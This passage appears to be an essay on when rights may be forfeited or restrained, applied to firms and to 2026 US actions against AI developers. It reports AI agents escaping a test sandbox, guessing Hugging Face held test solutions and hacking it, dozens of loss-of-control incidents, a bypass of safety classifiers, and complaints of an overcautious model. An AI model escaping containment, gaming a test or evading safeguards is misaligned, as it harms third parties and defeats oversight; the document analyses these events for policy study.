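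Rahimi didn't contest his girlfriend's evidence when he had the chance, and both sides consented to the order, so the case provides little evidence of how well a hearing separates dangerous people from harmless ones. The justices also left open whether a legislature may disarm whole categories of people it considers dangerous without a finding about each person. The penalty was much broader than the ban, because when Rahimi broke the law, having a gun under such an order carried up to ten years in prison, which takes away most of a person's freedom.

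### When the loss spreads

The older doctrine of civil death had few of these limits. Under English common law, and later under statutes in some American states, a person convicted of a serious crime could lose the power to own property, make contracts or sue. In England, the convict's heirs could also lose the right to inherit through him. Locke's rule that a father's wrongs forfeit nothing belonging to his children would have forbidden that. Civil death also exposed the convict to wrongs unrelated to his crime. A forger who could no longer sue had no remedy if a neighbour cheated him, even though cheating him protected nobody from forgery.

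Felony disenfranchisement, the loss of the vote after a serious conviction, is a surviving example. Many American states bar people in prison from voting, and some extend the ban for years after release, or permanently for certain crimes. Miller (2012), in *Are Human Rights Conditional*, notes that both sides in a dispute about voting bans appeared to accept that a sufficiently grave crime forfeits the right to vote, but disagreed about which crimes were grave enough. He also complains that philosophers who defend human rights usually don't explain when a state may restrict them.

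A supporter of disenfranchisement could argue that people who break serious laws have no claim to help make them. But this argument about who deserves a say gives no obvious reason to take away only the vote. It might equally justify barring a burglar from writing to a newspaper about sentencing. It also doesn't explain why someone who has served a proportionate sentence should still be unable to vote ten years later.

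Wellman's theory doesn't rule out taking away a wrongdoer's vote as part of his punishment. He need not lose the same right that he violated, so the main question would be whether the whole sentence was proportionate. A state has less choice about which right to take if its aim is prevention. Taking a burglar's vote prevents no burglaries, so it can't be defended as a way to restrain the danger he poses. There is a better case for taking the vote of an official who has stuffed ballot boxes, but banning him from running elections would deal with that danger and leave him his vote.

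## Whether firms forfeit rights as people do

A dangerous driver can lose his licence without losing his right to vote, because taking away his vote would not make the roads safer. By analogy, an AI developer that endangers other people would lose the freedom to release models but could still choose its staff, write its terms of use and criticise the government. The analogy depends on the assumptions that the developer had a right to release models, that it lost that right through its own conduct, and that it lost no other rights.

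Both sides of the dispute over AI safety have drawn comparisons with cars. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the law required safeguards whether the product was "a car or a toy", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already compared AI safeguards to seat belts and traffic laws, which made driving safer without stopping it.

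But the comparison tends to confuse drivers with cars, which a state judges separately. Blocking one of Merrow's models is like refusing to approve one car design, while banning Merrow from releasing any model is like revoking a driver's licence. American law, however, doesn't require a licence to release a model.

That affects what procedure a developer can demand. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend a driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver was likely to be at fault. People come to depend on a licence for their living, so the state can't cancel it without a fair procedure. Someone who has never passed the driving test has a much weaker claim to a hearing. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect few due-process problems with licensing AI models, but they want regulators to specify what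 entitlement a developer has to build models and when it begins. Merrow would probably have a stronger claim to a hearing over a model already on sale than over one still waiting for approval.

### What rights a company has to lose

One view is that a company has only the rights the state gave it. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "the mere creature of law", with only the properties that its charter confers. The political theorist David Ciepley takes a similar view in *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), arguing that people could not create a modern business corporation just by signing contracts. The state lets the company own property in its own name, shields that property from the shareholders' personal creditors, and backs the board's authority over it.

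If that is right, the state doesn't need forfeiture, because it can attach terms to the powers it grants and withdraw those powers under the terms, whether or not the company has done anything wrong.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a power of this kind over OpenAI in 2025, when it wanted to change from a nonprofit to a for-profit structure. They could complicate or even halt the plan because OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, as The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025) explains. During their review, they pressed OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, eventually cleared the change under a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California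 attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

So regulators used their power over OpenAI's structure as leverage to get promises about its models. This is easier to defend than the phone call about Merrow's columns, because OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity to build AI for humanity's benefit, and the safety of its models affects whether a new structure would serve that purpose.

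The charter view justifies less control than it seems to. Marshall's court ruled for the college, holding that its charter was a contract that New Hampshire could not rewrite. States responded by reserving the power to amend later charters. But a charter grants a corporate form, not the ability to train models. Merrow's founders could in principle have formed a partnership and trained the same model, which would have been just as dangerous. And if Merrow is incorporated in Delaware, the view supports a special claim over it by Delaware, but not by California or the federal government.

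The people involved in a company also have rights that didn't come from its charter. If a state dissolved Merrow, its engineers could still speak and work elsewhere, its shareholders would own whatever remained after its debts, and its users could still claim refunds. In 2020 New York's attorney general asked a court to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit chartered in the state, alleging that its executives had misused its money. Judge Joel Cohen dismissed that request in 2022, though the case against the executives continued. He found that the attorney general had not alleged the kind of public harm that would justify dissolution, and he worried about the speech and assembly rights of millions of members.

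American courts often treat a company's rights as a way of protecting the people connected with it. In *Citizens United* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending and described corporations as associations of citizens. In *Hobby Lobby* (2014), it interpreted a religious freedom statute to let a family-owned chain of craft shops refuse, on religious grounds, to cover certain contraceptives in its staff health insurance. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in that decision that corporations are given rights to protect the people connected with them.

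On this view, a regulator has to ask whose rights an order restricts. Blocking Merrow's model is much easier to justify than stopping the newspaper columns, because the block costs shareholders money while stopping the columns silences a particular person. Whether a model is itself protected speech is a separate dispute. The view does make forfeiture hard to explain, though. If Merrow's rights belong to its shareholders and staff, a manager's misconduct can't forfeit them, any more than Locke's robber could forfeit his children's share of the family's goods. The state would then have to justify its order by the danger rather than by anyone's guilt.

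The people behind a company may also want different things. Hobby Lobby's owners won a religious exemption from covering certain contraceptives, which partly disadvantaged employees who wanted that coverage, so it isn't always obvious whom a company represents.

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that a company can itself be a wrongdoer, because its organisation chart and established policies turn the acts of individuals into decisions of the company. *Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit, explains why those decisions can differ from what the members think.

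| Director | Is the model dangerous? | Should Merrow hold back dangerous models? | Should Merrow hold back this model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's votes contradict each other even though each director is consistent. To avoid this, the board might vote only on the first two questions and accept the conclusion that follows from them. Merrow would then hold back a model that two of its three directors want to release. That decision belongs to the company in a way that it doesn't belong to most of the directors.

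A company that can decide things in this way can plausibly do wrong and forfeit rights in its own name. French thought such companies could have whatever rights moral persons ordinarily have. List and Pettit instead think a company's rights should depend on how well those rights serve people, so the law can give a company fewer rights than a human being. American law already does this in places. For example, a company can't claim the privilege against self-incrimination that a person has.

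The agency can block Merrow's model under any of these views. The views differ more on the columns and the terms of use. Under the charter view, the rights of individuals are the main protection for these, while under the other two the company also has some standing to object. Only under the view of French, List and Pettit is it natural to say that the company has forfeited something.

### Restraint without fault

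Merrow hasn't done anything wrong, so forfeiture can't explain why the agency may block its model. Liability to prevention can explain it, because the model would be dangerous in the hands of some users. Similarly, a state can suspend the licence of a careful driver who develops epilepsy, and it bars twelve-year-olds from driving without accusing them of anything.

Licensing depends on this kind of restraint. In the scheme that Mark and Scher examine, a developer would have to show that a model was safe before training it, publishing its weights or selling access to it. They compare this with the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. A drug company must wait for permission even if it has an excellent record.

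Suppose Merrow had hidden the failed test and then fixed the problem. It would deserve a fine for hiding the test, but the repaired model should go on sale. If Merrow had been honest and careful but couldn't fix the model, it would deserve no fine, but the model should stay off the market. A law that treated the block as a punishment would block the repaired model and allow the unrepaired one. It might also block a careless company's model while letting a well-behaved rival release an equally dangerous one.

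Under a preventive rule, Merrow could lose its main product even if it did everything right. This is a drawback compared with a forfeiture rule, which would let Merrow keep its freedom by obeying the law.

### When one lost permission ends a company

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in late 2001. As regulators began to investigate, Andersen staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the whole firm in March 2002, and in June a jury convicted it of obstruction. The sentence was a fine of $500,000 and five years' probation, which a firm with about $9 billion in annual revenue could have survived.

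But federal rules barred convicted felons from auditing public companies, and Andersen agreed to stop this work by the end of August. It had about 28,000 employees in the United States, few of whom had worked on Enron. In 2005, when hardly any of the firm was left, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the jury instructions had not properly required jurors to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

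The ban on auditing public companies was legally a limited loss, like losing a driver's licence. Andersen could still have advised companies on tax or audited private ones. But auditing public companies was the core of its business, and many clients had left after the indictment, before a conviction triggered the ban. Customers can therefore make a penalty much broader than the law does.

Andersen may be an unusual case. The lawyer Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none (*Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, 2013). An auditor's business depends on its reputation for honesty, so a conviction for obstructing an investigation hurts it more than it would hurt an oil company.

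An AI developer could also be vulnerable because it depends on new models to replace old ones. Suppose Merrow has $2.4 billion in the bank, earns $300 million a month from its current models, and spends $500 million a month on wages and computing contracts (again, invented figures). If a regulator banned all its new releases, Merrow would run out of money in a year, even if it kept every customer. Blocking one model would be much less dangerous if Merrow could release another.

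Andersen's fate also gave prosecutors leverage over other firms. In 2005 another large accounting firm, KPMG, faced possible charges over illegal tax shelters. It avoided prosecution by paying $456 million, accepting limits on its tax work and taking on a monitor. It had limited, and later cut off, payments for the legal defence of employees under suspicion. A federal judge, Lewis Kaplan, found that prosecutors had pressured the firm to do this and had violated the employees' right to counsel. In 2008 an appeals court upheld his dismissal of the charges against thirteen of them. The concessions KPMG made to survive came partly at the expense of its employees, whose rights it had no authority to give up.

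American law has several other ways to restrain a company.

| Measure | What the company loses | What keeps it narrow | How it can spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate probation | Freedom to run its affairs outside a court's conditions, for up to five years | The conditions should relate to the offence and the aims of sentencing | A later violation can bring conditions on another subject |
| Court-appointed monitor | Some privacy, since an outsider checks its compliance | The order says what the monitor may examine | The monitor asks for wider access, usually at the company's expense |
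| Debarment | New government contracts, generally for up to three years | Private customers can still buy | It covers every division unless the decision says otherwise, and other customers may follow |
| Charter revocation | Its legal existence | A judge can refuse it as excessive | Staff, investors and customers all lose the company |

Probation can give a court control over conduct unrelated to a company's crime, as it did with the Californian utility PG&E. A gas pipeline explosion in 2010 killed eight people, and a jury later convicted PG&E of breaking pipeline safety rules and obstructing the investigation. While it was on probation, its power lines started several deadly wildfires. In 2019 the judge, William Alsup, barred it from paying dividends until it complied with the rules on clearing trees near power lines.

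It would be hard to call Judge Alsup's probation conditions an abuse. His final report counted more than 100 deaths in fires that PG&E had started during its five years of probation, and he thought the company was still a menace to California. The conditions were much broader than the loss of a driving licence, but they were still too weak to make the company safe.

Courts sometimes limit a monitor to a narrower task. After a judge found in 2013 that Apple had conspired to raise the price of e-books, she appointed an outside lawyer to review its antitrust compliance. Apple complained about his fees and his requests to interview senior executives and directors. An appeals court let him continue on the understanding that he would check whether Apple had suitable policies and training, not search for new violations. A similar monitor at Merrow could check, without reading drafts of the columns,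 whether engineers had followed the rules for using a dangerous model.

A company can survive debarment if its other business is large enough. BP lost access to new federal contracts from 2012 to 2014 after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but it could still sell fuel to everyone else. Under federal rules, debarment is meant to protect the government, not punish the supplier, so it is another form of prevention. It would threaten a developer's existence only if the government was its main customer or if other customers stopped buying too.

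### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face's investigators believe an agent had guessed that the platform might hold solutions to the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from five days in July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to such tests.

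California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments while assuring the public that the experiments were under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, and that the larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

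OpenAI said the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). If the other labs' tests are equally unsafe, that is a good objection to a preventive order covering only OpenAI. But it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public, which is about the company's own conduct. OpenAI also denies stonewalling the investigation and says it has strengthened its safeguards.

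The state relies on two old and flexible ideas. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. "Unfair" is a much more flexible standard than "failed the biology test", but Bonta has to persuade a judge that it applies.

California is seeking injunctions against OpenAI, the return of money gained unfairly, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of the two OpenAI organisations in the suit, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a million misled users against each, the total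 would be $5 billion. Fear of the larger penalty could lead OpenAI to settle on terms that no judge would have ordered.

The injunction could be fairly narrow. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. These measures would affect training and internal use more than release, but they address the kind of harm alleged. California alleges that an agent escaped during a training run in September, and that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the run continued for another two hours. An order requiring such runs to stop automatically would address this problem and leave most of the company's operations unaffected.

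In its complaint, the state also blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and a remedy for that would be much harder to limit. A court could order changes to bonuses, promotions or the board's duties, all of which could be relevant to safety. The state's narrower demands are easier to defend, because outsiders can more easily check whether a sandbox works than whether a culture has improved.

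The case may matter even without a broad order. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. But a settlement could end the case before much of that evidence becomes public.

### A freeze on more capable models

Four days before California's suit, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It then quotes warnings from company leaders and argues that developers who cannot control their systems must stop.

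The plaintiffs want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model (Athrappully, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, 2026). They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). The companies could keep selling their existing models.

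This ban is formally narrow, since Google could still hire whom it liked, set its prices and criticise the lawsuit. But the ban would still have an enormous effect, because a frontier developer exists mainly to build better models, and investors pay for its computers for that reason. It would resemble Andersen's loss of audit work more than a driver's loss of a licence, especially for a company that sells little except AI.

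The ban also makes little sense as forfeiture. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Google can't forfeit a right because of what OpenAI did. Nor does a company forfeit a right because an executive warned about AI, since a warning isn't a wrong. The plaintiffs do allege that all five companies are breaking the law by creating a public nuisance, but the argument for a freeze rests mostly on future danger. Future danger could justify restraining Google if its next model were dangerous enough, but the evidence would have to be about that model.

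Prevention doesn't fit the proposed limit perfectly either. If the court measured each company against its own best model, the company with the weakest model would face the strictest limit and could not build a model as capable as one a competitor was already selling. A common limit based on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem. "More capable" is also hard to apply when a new model is better at designing drugs but worse at hacking.

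It is also unclear when the freeze would end. Phil Aroneanu, who runs one of the plaintiff groups, wants it to last until the technology is under control and Americans have "a say and a stake in its future", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. A court could try to define control with a safety test, but a public stake in the future of AI is a political aim, which a developer could fail to meet even if it made every model safe.

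Neither suit had produced a reported ruling by late November. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs such as the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property, but the state doesn't have to. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, a kind of loss that California's supreme court accepted in a 2023 case about a health insurer.

Other states want remedies that are harder to connect to the harm they allege. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they want penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can align them with human values. A chatbot's conversations with teenagers are weak evidence for that restriction,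 though self-improving AI may well need restrictions.

Florida had sued in June over similar harms, and in September it asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. After that filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had more safeguards. The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI had its own reasons to pause after the Hugging Face attack, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed.

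## How the US government controlled model releases in 2026

The suits against OpenAI had produced no reported ruling by late November, but in June the federal government had forced a frontier model off the market in a single afternoon. Congress had given the government no power designed to control model releases. Between spring and autumn, it relied on private refusals, an executive order, export law, requests and a signed pledge.

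### A refusal with no law behind it

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not sell it to the public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software before attackers found the weaknesses. Anthropic then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

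When Anthropic wanted to give more companies access that spring, the White House said no. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had the legal authority to refuse, but Anthropic complied. The European Union wanted access for its own important firms, and Mowshowitz couldn't tell whether the White House refused for security reasons or to punish the Europeans. Officials didn't have to give a legal reason because they hadn't used any legal power.

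The refusal apparently wasn't final, because by June the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked. By then, according to the Post, the longer list had damaged trust, and the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls.

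### An order that denied creating licences

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".

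Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. That limit covers only the section itself, so developers could still need permission under other laws. Section 5 preserves all the authority that agencies already have by law and bars anyone from enforcing the order against the government. The Commerce Department could therefore turn to export controls ten days later without breaching the order, even though officials had told the industry for months that they opposed licensing.

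### How a rule about foreigners switched off a model for everyone

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Amazon's researchers found a way around the classifiers. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this on a call with White House officials, and then spoke to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

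The next day officials pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model, but he did not commit to doing so. The company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. By 10 p.m. both models were offline everywhere.

Lutnick hadn't forbidden Anthropic to serve Americans. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he required a licence before any "foreign person", wherever located, could use either model, and the requirement would last until further notice. That became a shutdown for everybody in four steps:

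1. The government treats giving a controlled model to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because a French engineer working in Chicago counted too.
2. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.
3. It had no time to build one. People close to the company say it had 90 minutes' warning, the order took effect at once, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.
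4. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, mentions accounts that the company had to suspend internal use as well.

Switching the model off was the only safe way to comply, because a rough check would have missed some foreign users. Suppose Merrow had 100 million users, 40 million of them foreign. A hurriedly built filter that caught 99% of the foreign users would still have let 400,000 use the model, and each of them might have put Merrow in breach of the order.

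The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after nineteen days offline.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and knew that a nationality rule would do it. This is probably right, since officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether. One official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems (*Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026), a condition that has little to do with users' nationality.

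There is also evidence that the government's worry about foreign users was real. Lutnick's letter mentioned military intelligence users in China and Russia, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the decision to suspected Chinese access to Mythos. This worry would explain a rule about foreign users, but not a request to take Fable 5 away from Americans.

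The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Other specialists pointed out that customers use AI models remotely and that the export regulations don't control remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also raise free speech problems. But Anthropic complied and negotiated. Even a company with a good legal argument risks criminal penalties if it disobeys while it waits for a judge to rule.

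### Two accounts of one afternoon

The government and Anthropic disagree about nearly everything that happened before the letter arrived. The main sources are anonymous officials and people close to the company, who spoke to Politico for *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) and to Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

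| Point in dispute | Government officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | They had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test of the June order | Officials had reviewed the model and raised no objection |
| Reaching Amodei | He was at a wellness retreat and unavailable | There was no retreat, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes |
| Warning | Export controls were a last resort after hours of begging | Officials set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat |
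| The bypass | It opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger model | It found minor flaws that weaker models could also find |

There could have been both hours of calls and a 90-minute deadline. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first asked for Amodei around noon. The time between his joining the calls and the letter was about four hours if that meant noon in Washington, but only about one hour if it meant noon in California.

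The published evidence about the bypass favours Anthropic. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Amazon's researchers. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but more than 80 security executives and experts supported its position in an open letter within two days of the order, and the Atlantic Council later counted over 100. Officials said that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that they had "proof", but the government didn't publish it.

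The officials' alarm was still understandable. Anthropic says that only the most skilled human experts can match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. An official who hears on Thursday that the safeguards have a weakness can't know by Friday how serious it is. That uncertainty could justify a pause of a few days, but it is a weaker reason for a pause of nineteen days.

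Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the main issue was Anthropic's "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A senior official complained to Fox Business of "recklessness". Yet a week after the order, Trump said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and was not a security threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

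The administration denied any connection with its earlier disputes with Anthropic, including the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. But the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the connection when he wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Officials and company executives said the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's most advanced models at the time.

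### What Anthropic agreed to

By the time the government lifted the controls, Anthropic had changed Fable 5 and made several promises. The table combines the promises that Lutnick listed in his letter lifting the order with those that Anthropic published the same day. It sorts them by whether they serve the government's stated purpose of stopping people from using the models for cyberattacks.

| Undertaking | Germane to the cyber risk? | Reason |
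|---|---|---|
| Add a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique | Yes | It repairs the fault that prompted the order |
| Look for security risks and report malicious activity | Yes | Attackers try new methods after a release |
| Tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and let them test the fixes | Yes | Officials would hear of the next one from Anthropic |
| Keep Mythos 5 to approved American organisations | Yes | Fewer people could misuse it, although officials get a say in who the customers are |
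| Work towards a common security standard for the industry | Yes | Companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is |
| Give officials early access to future models and their safeguards | Yes for hacking, no for other subjects | The promise covers every area relevant to national security |
| Provide staff for "shared government priorities" and computing power for government research | No, except for security testing | Fable 5 could be safe without it, and the priorities could be anything |

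Most of the list is relevant, and none of it concerns Anthropic's restrictions on military use, its management or its political opinions. That counts against the fear that a government will use a release control to retaliate over unrelated disputes. The evidence is limited, though, because the two sides negotiated in private and the government didn't publish the agreement. Anthropic also says its list mixes work it was already doing with new proposals, so it is unclear which promises the government asked for and which the company volunteered.

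Anthropic says the new classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Customers had already complained that Fable 5 was too cautious.

The promise about Mythos 5 also remained in place after the government dropped the licence requirement behind it. Lutnick announced that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a licence any more, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic could then have offered Mythos 5 to all its Glasswing partners without breaking the order, but it said it would keep coordinating with the government on who else could have it.

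### GPT-5.6 and the lists of partners

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was limiting the launch at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on Twitter and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company said such a process should not become the long-term default, as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US government sign off*. OpenAI said it had agreed to the request because doing so seemed the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

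The Commerce Department's CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The general launch came on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview. *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and adding that the June order bars mandatory licensing. The official's first claim was probably legally correct. But the order doesn't bar licensing under other laws, and a week earlier Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

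*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is very plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. OpenAI might have accepted a short delay anyway because it wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer or shared the security concern. Altman later described the talks as collaborative and said OpenAI had made "many changes" after them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

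In mid-July CNBC reported that officials had begun to decide which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, through a programme called Gold Eagle. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. The White House said that participation was voluntary. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, so the details are uncertain, but the report fits what had happened since spring. The White House had vetoed additions to one company's list, and the June order had then invited developers to choose partners with the government, which now had the final say if CNBC's sources were right.

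The Center for American Progress imagines a president who uses that power to give his own party, but not the other, early access to a powerful model before an election. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

### A secret framework and a public pledge

The June order had asked for a framework, which officials presented to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to it. The administration had no plans to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from leaks, which Nolan (2026) collects in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

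The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to be exempt, including the Chinese models that worry US officials most. Some American developers of open models fear that customers will prefer products with the government's approval.

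During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff might lose some access to their model while the government tests it. It isn't clear from the leaked phrase whose employees are meant, but if she is right, a review of releases would also restrict internal deployment, which the June order hardly affected. Some safety advocates would welcome that. It would also make a 30-day review much more disruptive for a developer whose engineers rely on the new model.

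Supporters and opponents of more regulation raised similar objections to the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation compared it to a rulebook that only the companies can read, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it, including whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

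By then Trump had also signed a public agreement with the industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September. Leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it too. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to monitor them for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole arrangement.

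The accord covers more of a developer's work than Lutnick's letter did, since it extends to training and the organisation of the board, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Officials can't use it to delay a sale, so it probably gives the government much less leverage than a 30-day review of a finished model. That could change if Congress turns it into law, which the signatories accept may eventually make sense.

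### Scope, reach and leverage

The government's legal power was narrow on paper, since Lutnick's letter covered only foreign access to two named Anthropic models. But officials used this power over exports to carry out a safety recall, and the letter's limits didn't confine them to the issue of foreign access. They seem to have used no legal power for the spring refusal and the GPT-5.6 request.

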